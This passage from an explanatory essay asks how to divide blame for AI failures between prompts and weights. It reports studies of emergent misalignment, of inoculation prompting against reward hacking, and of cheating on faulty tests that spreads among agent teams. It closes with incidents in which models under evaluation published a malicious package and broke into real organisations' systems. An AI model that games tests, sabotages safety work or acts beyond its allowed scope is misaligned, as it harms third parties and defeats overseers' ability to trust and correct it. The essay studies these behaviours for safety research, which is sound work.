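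In this invented example, an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. The company with the refund assistant has found a direction for overpromising, v = (0.6, 0.8). It has length 1, so the projection of an activation (x, y) on it is 0.6x + 0.8y. The company measures the activation just before the model replies, under the plain prompt and under the pressing one. It then fine-tunes the model on sales transcripts and repeats both measurements.

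| | Plain prompt | Pressing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Original weights** | (2, 1), projection 2 | (3, 4), projection 5 |
| **Fine-tuned weights** | (4, 2), projection 4 | (5, 5), projection 7 |

The pressing prompt adds 3 to the projection with either set of weights, and fine-tuning adds 2 under either prompt. Together they raise the projection by 5, from 2 to 7, and we can attribute 3 of that to the prompt and 2 to the fine-tuning. The two effects don't interact, so we don't need Shapley's rule.

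We still can't divide the full 7, because the original model already had a projection of 2 under the plain prompt, which came from its earlier training and that prompt together. A projection of zero means only that the activation is at right angles to v, so it doesn't mean that the trait is absent in the way that zero newtons means no force. The company has to choose a baseline, here the original weights with the plain prompt, and can divide only the change from it.

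### Whether prompts and training use the same direction

The strongest evidence that prompts and weights act through a common measure comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) took an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any such fine-tuning and had it read each response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical both times, any difference in activations came from the system prompt. Nadaf used these differences to find a few directions (a subspace) in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations, then tested whether fine-tuning used the same directions.

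| | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned on bad examples** | 27.7% |
| **The same, with the subspace removed throughout fine-tuning** | 0.0% |
| **The same, with a random subspace removed instead** | 27.5% |
| **Never fine-tuned, with the subspace added at five increasing strengths** | 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4% |

Fine-tuning depended on directions that Nadaf found using prompts alone. The evidence is causal, because removing the subspace prevented the misalignment and adding it produced misalignment.

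But when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that had already been fine-tuned, misalignment fell by only 36 per cent (uncertainty range 17 to 52 per cent). The rest may depend on other parts of the model, or the removal may have been too weak. An investigator who treated the projection as fine-tuning's entire contribution could therefore miss most of it. All of this evidence also comes from one model, and removing the subspace during training stopped that model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning to play a bad character at all.

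*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a more complicated result for another model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The researchers found a misalignment direction in a copy trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice. This increased the medical copy's misalignment, whereas removing that copy's own direction reduced it, as expected. Nadaf had found that fine-tuning moved three models in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 out of 1, but all three had learned from bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. The direction may be common to models trained on similar kinds of text and not to misaligned models generally, whereas a common measure would have to work the same way whatever text the model was trained on.

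More encouragingly, a direction can last through a model's training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B could still steer the finished model. This gives some basis for comparing two stages of one model along the same direction. Unrelated models lack that basis, because their activations can differ even in how many numbers they contain. A researcher could find a sycophancy direction in Grok and another in Claude, but three units along one wouldn't be comparable to three units along the other. The company in the example compared a prompt only with a round of fine-tuning, not with the weights as a whole.

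### Adding up in log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how two influences combine. One was a series of up to 128 examples in the context, in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for instance, a psychopath would. The other was steering, which means adding a multiple m of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They treat the model's answers as a belief about which persona it should take on. Steering changes the prior, the belief that the model starts with, and examples are evidence. For N examples, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona are:

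log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the prior without steering, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ sets how much the examples matter, and α sets how quickly the effect of further examples shrinks. Bigelow and colleagues estimated these parameters from part of their data on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used them to predict the rest. The predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas.

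Suppose, with invented values, that b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and the steering adds 3 to the log-odds. Sixteen examples then add another 4, because the square root of 16 is 4.

| | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | −6 (0.2%) | −2 (12%) |
| **Steering** | −3 (5%) | +1 (73%) |

The examples add 4 and the steering adds 3, whichever comes first. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

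N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the invented case, the crossover comes at 36 examples without steering and 9 with it. Bigelow and colleagues' predicted crossovers correlated with the measured values at 0.97.

These fits are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about rare failures. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is large in log-odds but barely affects a correlation between probabilities, so the sum could be wrong for rare failures even when the correlation is high. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the pattern broke down when they steered too strongly, and that steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

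A more basic problem is that the equation doesn't separate the weights from the prompt. The term γN^(1−α) can't be assigned to the prompt alone, leaving b as the weights' contribution, because γ measures how strongly these particular weights respond to an example. In a model with a γ of 2, the same 16 examples would add 8 instead of 4. With a negative γ they would push the other way, much as the same prefix raised some of Vera Zúñiga's models and lowered others. Bigelow and colleagues separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of steering, and both effects depend on the weights.

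Fine-tuning does not seem to add the same amount to a model's activations whatever the prompt, so it probably can't take the place of steering. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares several fine-tuned models with the originals and reports that fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts about the subject of the fine-tuning as on neutral ones. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning produces similar shifts on test questions that resemble the training questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use the activations that a question produced before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers to it would be afterwards.

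The sales transcripts in the example probably resemble the pressing prompt more than the plain one. Suppose fine-tuning therefore adds 6 under the pressing prompt and still adds 2 under the plain one. The bottom-right projection becomes 11. The prompt now adds 3 with the original weights and 7 with the fine-tuned weights, and 4 of the 9 units of change are interaction. The company has the same problem with projections that it had with failure rates.

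### The weights in the prompt's push

Another way to put both causes on one scale is to treat a prompt as a temporary change to the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that this is possible in a precise sense. In a typical layer, a step called attention gathers information from the context, and a small network then multiplies the result by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be what attention produces for a token when some of the context is missing, and a + δ what it produces with the full context. The model will give the same output without the missing text if we add this to W:

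ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying W + ΔW by a confirms this. Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², the result is Wa + Wδ, which is exactly what the network would have received with the full context. The formula requires a to be nonzero. It gives the smallest change to W that produces this result, and the change has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

Training changes W, and a prompt amounts to changing W, but the two changes are hard to compare directly because the prompt's equivalent change depends on W itself. With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose W = 5 and the context raises the output of attention from 2 to 6. The prompt is then equivalent to adding 10 to W, because 15 × 2 gives the same result as 5 × 6. In a model with W = −5, the same rise is equivalent to subtracting 10. The rise itself would probably differ between the models too, because attention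 has its own weights.

The equivalent change also differs from one token to the next. If the same context raises the output of attention from 1 to 2 for the next token, the model with W = 5 needs 5 added instead of 10. According to Dherin and colleagues, no single fixed change can generally reproduce a context exactly. They found an approximate one, which they call a "thought patch", for a one-layer model that predicts numbers from straight-line relationships. They checked the exact result on a ten-layer model trained on the same kind of task, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory but leaves models trained on language for later work.

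Dherin and colleagues note that the model never carries out this update. Under the theorem, two calculations have the same output, but one of them uses the model's own W throughout, so the theorem can't be used to separate the prompt's contribution from that of the weights. The 3 units in the refund example can't be used that way either, because the model produced that number by applying its weights to the words in the prompt.

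### More than a push

So far we have treated a prompt as a push along a line. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how good a description that is. They gave six models, three of which could also read images, the same texts or pictures after different questions. One pair of questions was "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" For each pair they looked for one rule that would turn the activations under the first question into those under the second. The simplest rule adds the same vector to everything, while a more flexible one, called an affine map, also rotates, stretches and mixes the dimensions:

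push: h → h + b

affine map: h → b + (h − a)M

The plain push explained the largest share of the change in activations. It also moved the answers some way towards those for the second question when Cheng and Kriegeskorte substituted the transformed activations into a running model. But the activations came close to grouping the texts by emotion only with the affine map, partly because adding the same vector to every story leaves the distances between the stories unchanged. A more complicated, non-linear rule did only slightly better. Most of a prompt's effect on the activations may therefore be a fixed push, while the smaller part that depends on the text has a disproportionate effect. A projection that averages over many texts would largely miss that smaller part.

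A prompt can even reverse the direction that an investigator is measuring along. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements, with instructions either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they found the direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The two directions were roughly parallel in the earlier layers, then diverged until they were almost opposite in the later layers. This held across many wordings of the instruction to lie. An investigator who measured "truth" in a late layer, using the direction from the honest runs, could easily read a true statement as false once the prompt asked for lies, because the prompt would have changed the direction that separates true from false as well as the activations being measured.

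Different prompts for the same model are easier to compare. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied simple tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word, that were set either by a description or by examples. They looked for attention heads, small components of the attention step, whose output could be decoded into words describing the task, such as "opposite" or "reverse". On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73 per cent of these heads. The heads produced stronger signals under prompts that led to right answers, and boosting the signals under failing prompts corrected some of the failures. For these tasks, signal strength is a reasonable common measure of how well two prompts work, though it doesn't cover every failure and only compares prompts while the weights stay the same.

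### How much of the division survives

The company can still report that, relative to the plain prompt and the original weights, the pressing prompt raised the projection on a stated direction by 3 and fine-tuning raised it by 2, provided all four measurements show that each change adds about the same amount with or without the other. It also needs to check that the direction affects behaviour, by adding and removing it as Nadaf did and counting the false promises, because a large internal change may make no difference to the reply. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that, in tests on open models, trivial changes to a prompt could greatly alter how the input words combined to produce the output score, even when the output stayed the same.

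The figures of 3 and 2 would be differences made, in Sober's sense, rather than contributions like those of gravity and electricity. If the company had compared the pressing prompt with an even pushier one, the prompt's figure would have been negative. The same caution applies to a result in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026), where researchers made six specialised versions of each model by prompting and another six by fine-tuning. The fine-tuned versions were 1.4 to 6.8 times as far apart in their activations as the prompted ones. That is a fair comparison of those prompts with that amount of training, but other prompts or less training could have given a different ratio.

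The company also can't turn 3 and 2 into three-fifths and two-fifths of its false promises, because failure rates don't rise steadily with the projection, even if log-odds do, as they did with moderate steering in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment. It can predict how the log-odds would change if it withdrew the pressing prompt, undid the fine-tuning or did both, but only for this model and for prompts like the ones it tested. Bigelow and colleagues came closest to testing such predictions, with a full grid of prompts and internal changes, but their internal change was steering, which adds the same vector whatever the prompt. A test with real fine-tuning would have to include prompts that resemble the training data, because adding the two effects is most likely to fail for those prompts.

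## What if the prompt and the weights depend on each other?

In every table so far, a tester could combine any of the prompts with any of the weights. The refund company, for example, could run either model under either prompt. Outside a test, prompts and weights aren't paired at random. A developer may write a system prompt to suit one model, train a model on prompts, or let a model write much of what it reads next.

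### Good seed in good soil

Geneticists speak of gene-environment covariance when certain genotypes tend to occur in certain environments. Interaction concerns how much difference a soil makes to a given seed, whereas covariance concerns which seeds are in which soils. If we leave out interaction and error, the equation for the variance becomes:

V(total) = V(genotype) + V(environment) + 2Cov(genotype, environment)

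In an imaginary field, half the seed and half the soil are good. Good seed and good soil each add 10 cm to a plant's height, regardless of the other, so their effects don't interact.

| | Total variance | Genotype | Environment | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seed spread evenly over the soils** | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| **All the good seed in good soil** | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **All the good seed in poor soil** | 0 | 25 | 25 | −50 |

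When all the good seed is in good soil, half of the variance in height comes from the correlation between seed and soil, and the equation gives no basis for assigning that half to either one. If the good seed is all in poor soil instead, every plant has exactly one advantage and they all grow to the same height, so a researcher who saw only that field could easily conclude that neither seed nor soil mattered.

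Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, describe how covariance arises in people. Parents give their children both genes and a home, so a child with a genetic advantage at reading may also grow up among books. Children can also choose their surroundings. In one imaginary case, some children have a gene that makes them like the musty smell of books, so they read more and do better in IQ tests. Or other people may react to something genetic about a child. In 1972 Christopher Jencks and his colleagues imagined a nation that refuses to send red-haired children to school. The genes for red hair would then lower reading scores, and researchers using the usual methods would attribute the whole effect to genes. (Identical twins, for instance, would have the same hair and therefore the same lack of schooling.)

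Almost everyone counts the inherited home as environment, because the child's own genes did not produce it. The red-haired children's low scores are harder to classify, but the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin thought that calling them genetic was in "violent conflict" with ordinary ideas of causation. They accepted an effect as genetic only if the chain of causes stayed inside the body, and Block called the rest "indirect heritability". Sober reached a similar conclusion by appealing to common sense. Some geneticists did count the effects as genetic when children choose their own surroundings, because they saw the choosing as part of what the genotype does, but they did not extend this to discrimination.

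Lynch and Bourrat object that the book lovers and the red-haired children have the same causal structure. In both cases the genotype changes the surroundings, and the surroundings change the score. They therefore count both as genetic, and propose adding the covariance to heritability whenever it originates in the genotype:

heritability = [V(genotype) + 2Cov(genotype, environment that the genotype brings about)] / V(total)

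If good seed somehow attracted good soil, this would give 75 per cent for the field where they always occur together, though their argument seems to support 100 per cent, since the soils would then differ only because the seeds did. They deny that "genetic" has to mean unchangeable or blameless. Phenylketonuria is a standard example of a genetic disease, yet a special diet can prevent the damage. They suspect that people call the red-haired children's scores environmental mainly because someone other than the children is to blame.

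Their rule is consistent, unlike common sense in this case, but it concerns where a difference started. Everyone in Jencks's nation lives under the same ban on schooling for redheads, so the ban explains none of the variation in scores, even though lifting it would remove the whole difference.

A company that both trains a model and writes its system prompt, as xAI did with Grok, is like the parents. Its weights and prompts will be correlated in its logs. Testing every combination of weights and prompts separates their effects, unless the dependence arises during training or during the run itself.

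### Asking for bad behaviour in training

In October 2025, two groups published a counterintuitive technique that both called inoculation prompting. If the training data contains examples of a bad habit, the developer asks for that habit in the training prompts and stops asking once training is over.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on solutions to programming problems. Every solution was a cheat that hard-coded the answer to the one test included in the problem. In some runs, they kept the solutions the same but added a line to each training prompt saying that the code should work only on that test. When later given new problems without the line, the model trained with it cheated less and solved more than a model trained without it. With two of the four lines they tried, the model even solved more problems than before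 the fine-tuning. Irrelevant lines, such as an instruction not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so the meaning of the line mattered.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, used more harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they included a line about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

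Tan and colleagues suggest that the line makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model less. In a simplified case, a model chooses between a Spanish answer and an English one, and the training example is in Spanish. If the model gives Spanish a probability of p, the loss is −log p, and the example pushes the log-odds of Spanish up in proportion to 1 − p. Adding the line might raise p from 0.01 to 0.95, which would reduce the push from 0.99 to 0.05.

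The line can inoculate a model only if the model already responds to it. Tan and colleagues showed this by first training a model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob." That line then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar attempt with "You are Alice" and writing in capitals worked less well.

Anthropic tested the idea on reward hacking, in which a model cheats at a task to earn the rewards that reinforcement learning gives for successful outputs. Its researchers trained models on programming tasks from the company's own production training that were possible to cheat at. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this wider misbehaviour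 was 75 to 90 per cent lower. Anthropic has since begun to use the technique in training Claude.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) worked with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned more widely. A prompt that asked for cheating produced the highest average misalignment, the reverse of what Anthropic found. In a reply to a reader, the team agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much.

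In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced Anthropic's result using Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems with wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat became misaligned, but those whose training prompt called cheating aligned behaviour had about the same misalignment scores as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers then tried to put the same message into the weights by training the model, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But the documents, unlike the prompt, made misalignment worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs with neither the documents nor the prompt.

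This result comes from one model and one set of documents, and the documents had slightly raised misalignment before any cheating began. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that another way of inoculating a model at an earlier stage of training did help, reducing misaligned answers from 49 to 21 per cent on the subject of the bad training data and from 41 to 17 per cent on other subjects. Inoculation prompting still did better on the subject of the bad data and about equally well on other subjects.

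In these experiments, the same sentence can be part of the prompt or help shape the weights. "Cheating is acceptable" probably encourages cheating when a deployer writes it in a system prompt, but when developers put it in training prompts in Anthropic's experiment, it prevented worse behaviour later. If telling the model something was part of its training, nobody can divide a failure between what people told the model and how they trained it.

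A developer who has kept the training records can repeat the training without the sentence and measure how the finished model changes. That is a sound way to find the difference the sentence made, but only for a model that started from those weights. At each step, training calculates the new weights from the old weights and a piece of text:

new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(old weights, text)

Here L is the loss, ∇L gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The old weights also appear inside the gradient, so the change depends jointly on the weights and the text. Going back through training therefore replaces one joint effect with many smaller ones.

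### A cue that training made dangerous

How often a model shows emergent misalignment can depend on the prompt. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

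Dubiński and colleagues showed this dependence on context much more clearly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation, then asked it general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In half of the tests, a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

| Misaligned answers | Ordinary prompt | Python string requested |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o before fine-tuning** | about 0% | 0% |
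| **GPT-4o after fine-tuning** | under 0.4% | 22.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

Neither the request for a Python string nor the weights alone can explain the bad answers, because ordinary GPT-4o answers the same request harmlessly and the model that gave the bad answers passes the usual tests. Almost all of the effect comes from the interaction between prompt and weights. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which two small models cheated nearly every time with a hint from their training prompts and almost never without it. It concludes that the cheating was conditioned on the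 prompt "rather than deeply internalized". The cheating did depend on the prompt, but that dependence is itself stored in the models' weights.

A request for a Python string is like red hair in Jencks's nation because it does harm only where something reacts to it. Here the weights react to it, and the training data explains why. Misaligned answers stayed close to zero in models trained on secure code, so we can attribute the trigger's existence to the insecure code, relative to that alternative. In a particular conversation, though, the wording of the prompt still determines whether the user is likely to get a misaligned answer, and the user has no way of knowing which wording to avoid.

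Even the people who chose the training data may not know which prompts will trigger a behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of facts that fit Hitler's biography, all in an unusual answer format. When a question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then repeated the training with an inoculation line, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when given the training line. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the Hitler answers, as did an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. With the instruction to be funny, the rate was zero in some models and 90 per cent in others, though their training differed only in the random seed. An investigator with a complete record of the training data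 could not have determined from it which model had which trigger.

In one experiment that bears directly on Grok, the researchers gave models a system prompt that closely matches two of the three passages xAI blamed, about political correctness and about reflecting the tone of a post. The prompt produced no misalignment in ordinary GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code, but it produced a great deal in copies trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt. This is the closest evidence so far for the empty bottom row of the table for Grok, and it supports Mowshowitz's guess that other models could have been given such instructions without harm. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used general questions instead of the threads on X, and nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok's training contained anything comparable.

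These results also make the success of inoculation prompting harder to interpret. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that any fixed line in the training prompts, even an arbitrary one, can confine a habit to contexts that contain the line. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from testing the model without that line. This can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant lines worked much less well in Wichers and colleagues' experiment. Wichers and colleagues also found that inoculation made two of their six models more likely to misbehave when asked. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the training line as a learned trigger and tests further training in which the model practises answering normally when the line reappears.

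Anthropic's version may be safer because its models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the restored line from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. Including reasoning in the training data had a larger effect on DeepSeek-V3.1, but neither change removed the trigger. These tests used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

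### Agents that write one another's prompts

A chatbot's first reply depends on a prompt that other people wrote. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, soon has a context full of its own earlier code, notes and mistakes. When several agents work together, any output that one agent reads from another also counts as part of its prompt, even if both run on the same weights.

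Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments, mostly with the model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade it to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular tests, and told it to stop and explain if it could not finish. An honest agent would fail the test or report it. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated.

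Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared record of the code that each had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Nobody planted a cheat in these teams. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of agents cheated. Later, 94 per cent of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a further experiment Vaid planted the cheats, which makes it possible to compare how different models respond to the same record:

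| Agents that cheated | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-5.6-luna** | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| **gpt-4.1** | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| **gpt-5.6-terra** | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that included the record of an accepted cheat. The record's effect therefore depended on the weights, ranging from none to large.

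An agent's own history can have a similar effect. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. Vaid also gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The weights were the same throughout, so the tendency to cheat must have carried over through the context, and most of it disappeared when only the notes were passed on.

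It would be easy to conclude that the record caused the cheating and that the weights only supplied a general willingness. But when agents write the record themselves, its contents depend on their weights. Suppose that two models respond to any record identically, with 94 per cent of agents cheating if they see a cheat and 4 per cent if they don't. They differ only in the first round, when 1 per cent of agents cheat in one model and 10 per cent in the other. In teams of 16, and assuming that agents cheat independently at first, the second round looks like this:

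| | Cheat in the first round | See at least one teammate's cheat | Cheat in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model E** | 1% | 14% | 17% |
| **Model F** | 10% | 79% | 75% |

The difference of 9 points has grown to nearly 60. A tester who compared agents with the same kind of record would find no difference between the models in the second round and blame the record, while one who let whole teams run would find a large difference and blame the weights. Like the children who love the smell of books, Model F brings about the surroundings that then change its behaviour. Block would presumably call the extra cheating environmental, while Lynch and Bourrat would attribute it to the weights. A company choosing a model for its teams needs to compare whole teams, but one that wants to know what a planted cheat could do needs to compare the models with the record held fixed.

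The independence assumption is generous, since agents in a team work on the same problem and some problems lead to more cheating than others. Vaid found this in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating spread from a single planted cheater to 30 per cent of agents within four rounds, while on another, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating can spread even when it fails. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

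For agents, the most important history is that of the run, which is far shorter than that of training and much easier to record. In the teams where Vaid planted nothing, every recorded cheat can be traced to a first round in which agents had read only the task and the instructions. One sentence in those instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, seems to have caused most of the early cheating. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents without it in teams with an empty record. An investigator who traces the cheats to that first round no longer has to decide how much to blame the teammates. That leaves the sentence Vaid wrote and the model, which cheated in fewer than half of its runs with that sentence. The investigator cannot use the record of the run or the history of training to divide the blame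 for those first cheats between the two.

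## How can an investigator test where a particular failure came from?

Vaid planned the cheating experiments in advance, so running them with and without a particular sentence was easy. An investigator usually arrives after a failure and has one transcript of it. If she also has the model's weights, she can restart the model from any point in the transcript, change something and see what it does next. Researchers call this kind of work model forensics. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, it requires a saved transcript and a copy of the files the model was using. Live websites may have changed since, but another language model can imitate them with plausible replies.

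She can't count on getting the same run again, because the model draws its tokens at random. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an AI agent did. But she can rerun the model many times from the same point and count how often it fails, which nobody can do with one transcript. These are the main tests:

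| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the weights and edit the prompt** | Whether a piece of text made a difference to this model | Whether other models would have failed on the same text |
| **Keep the prompt and swap the model** | Whether these weights made a difference, given this text | What in the training was responsible |
| **Do both, and fill in the table** | How far prompt and weights interact, for the ones tested | How to divide the interaction |
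| **Rerun from several points in the transcript** | When the failure became likely | How a model would behave after a different beginning |
| **Search the training data** | Which episodes might have taught the behaviour | Whether they did, unless someone retrains the model without them |

Anthropic used most of these tests on a set of incidents in 2026, and changed its verdict.

### The first verdict

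Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, it tests how well the model can hack. In one kind of exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. On 30 July it described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The prompts also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

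In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its practice target, came across a real company with almost the same name, and attacked that instead. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, lost its target when the machine shut down on a timer. It then searched the internet and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

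Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.) It reasoned that the prompt had misled the models into mistaking real systems for part of the exercise. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which mentioned a fourth incident and judged the behaviour misaligned. It said the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task and had been reckless about harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because the evidence for them was what Claude had said.

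### Making the internet look real

If the July verdict is right and Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that the system was real should make it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model for five turns from two early points. At action 58 the model was only exploring, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the package. In some reruns, the researchers edited the preceding text to include signs of a real system, such as genuine-looking security certificates, and in others they added signs of a fake one.

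With the signs of reality added at action 67, Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of them, much as it did without the signs. At action 58 it did so in 74 to 89 per cent of reruns, whichever signs the researchers added. In some reruns the model wrote that it was looking at the real index "or a very complete simulation" and carried on.

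Then the researchers added a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 no longer tried to publish the package by its original route in any rerun, but in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

So the evidence affected Mythos 5's behavior, but only once it left no room for doubt. This is still consistent with part of the July explanation. The model may have thought it was likely in a simulation and been willing to continue unless it was certain it wasn't. A hunter who shoots at a rustling bush unless someone tells him a person is behind it may sincerely believe he is shooting at a deer, but most people would still call him reckless.

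*If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts a bad action as misalignment if the AI system knew that it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising. This definition doesn't fit the hunter very well, because Anthropic found no evidence in Mythos 5's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic's September verdict therefore needs a broader meaning of misalignment, one that includes carelessness about the truth. The verdict changed partly because of the new experiments and, I suspect, partly because Anthropic applied a stricter standard of care. Anthropic had already said in July that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed.

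Another test suggests that the context made the model worse at interpreting the evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79 per cent to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only three results, about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27 per cent. The comparison isn't quite even, because nobody asked the model this question during the original run. But the weights were the same both times, so the difference must come from the question and everything else in the context, including the false statement about internet access and the model's many earlier remarks about the simulation.

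Its own recent actions seem to have mattered a good deal. In a further test, the researchers inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| **None** | 90% |
| **One** | 55% |
| **Two** | 45% |
| **Three** | 40% |
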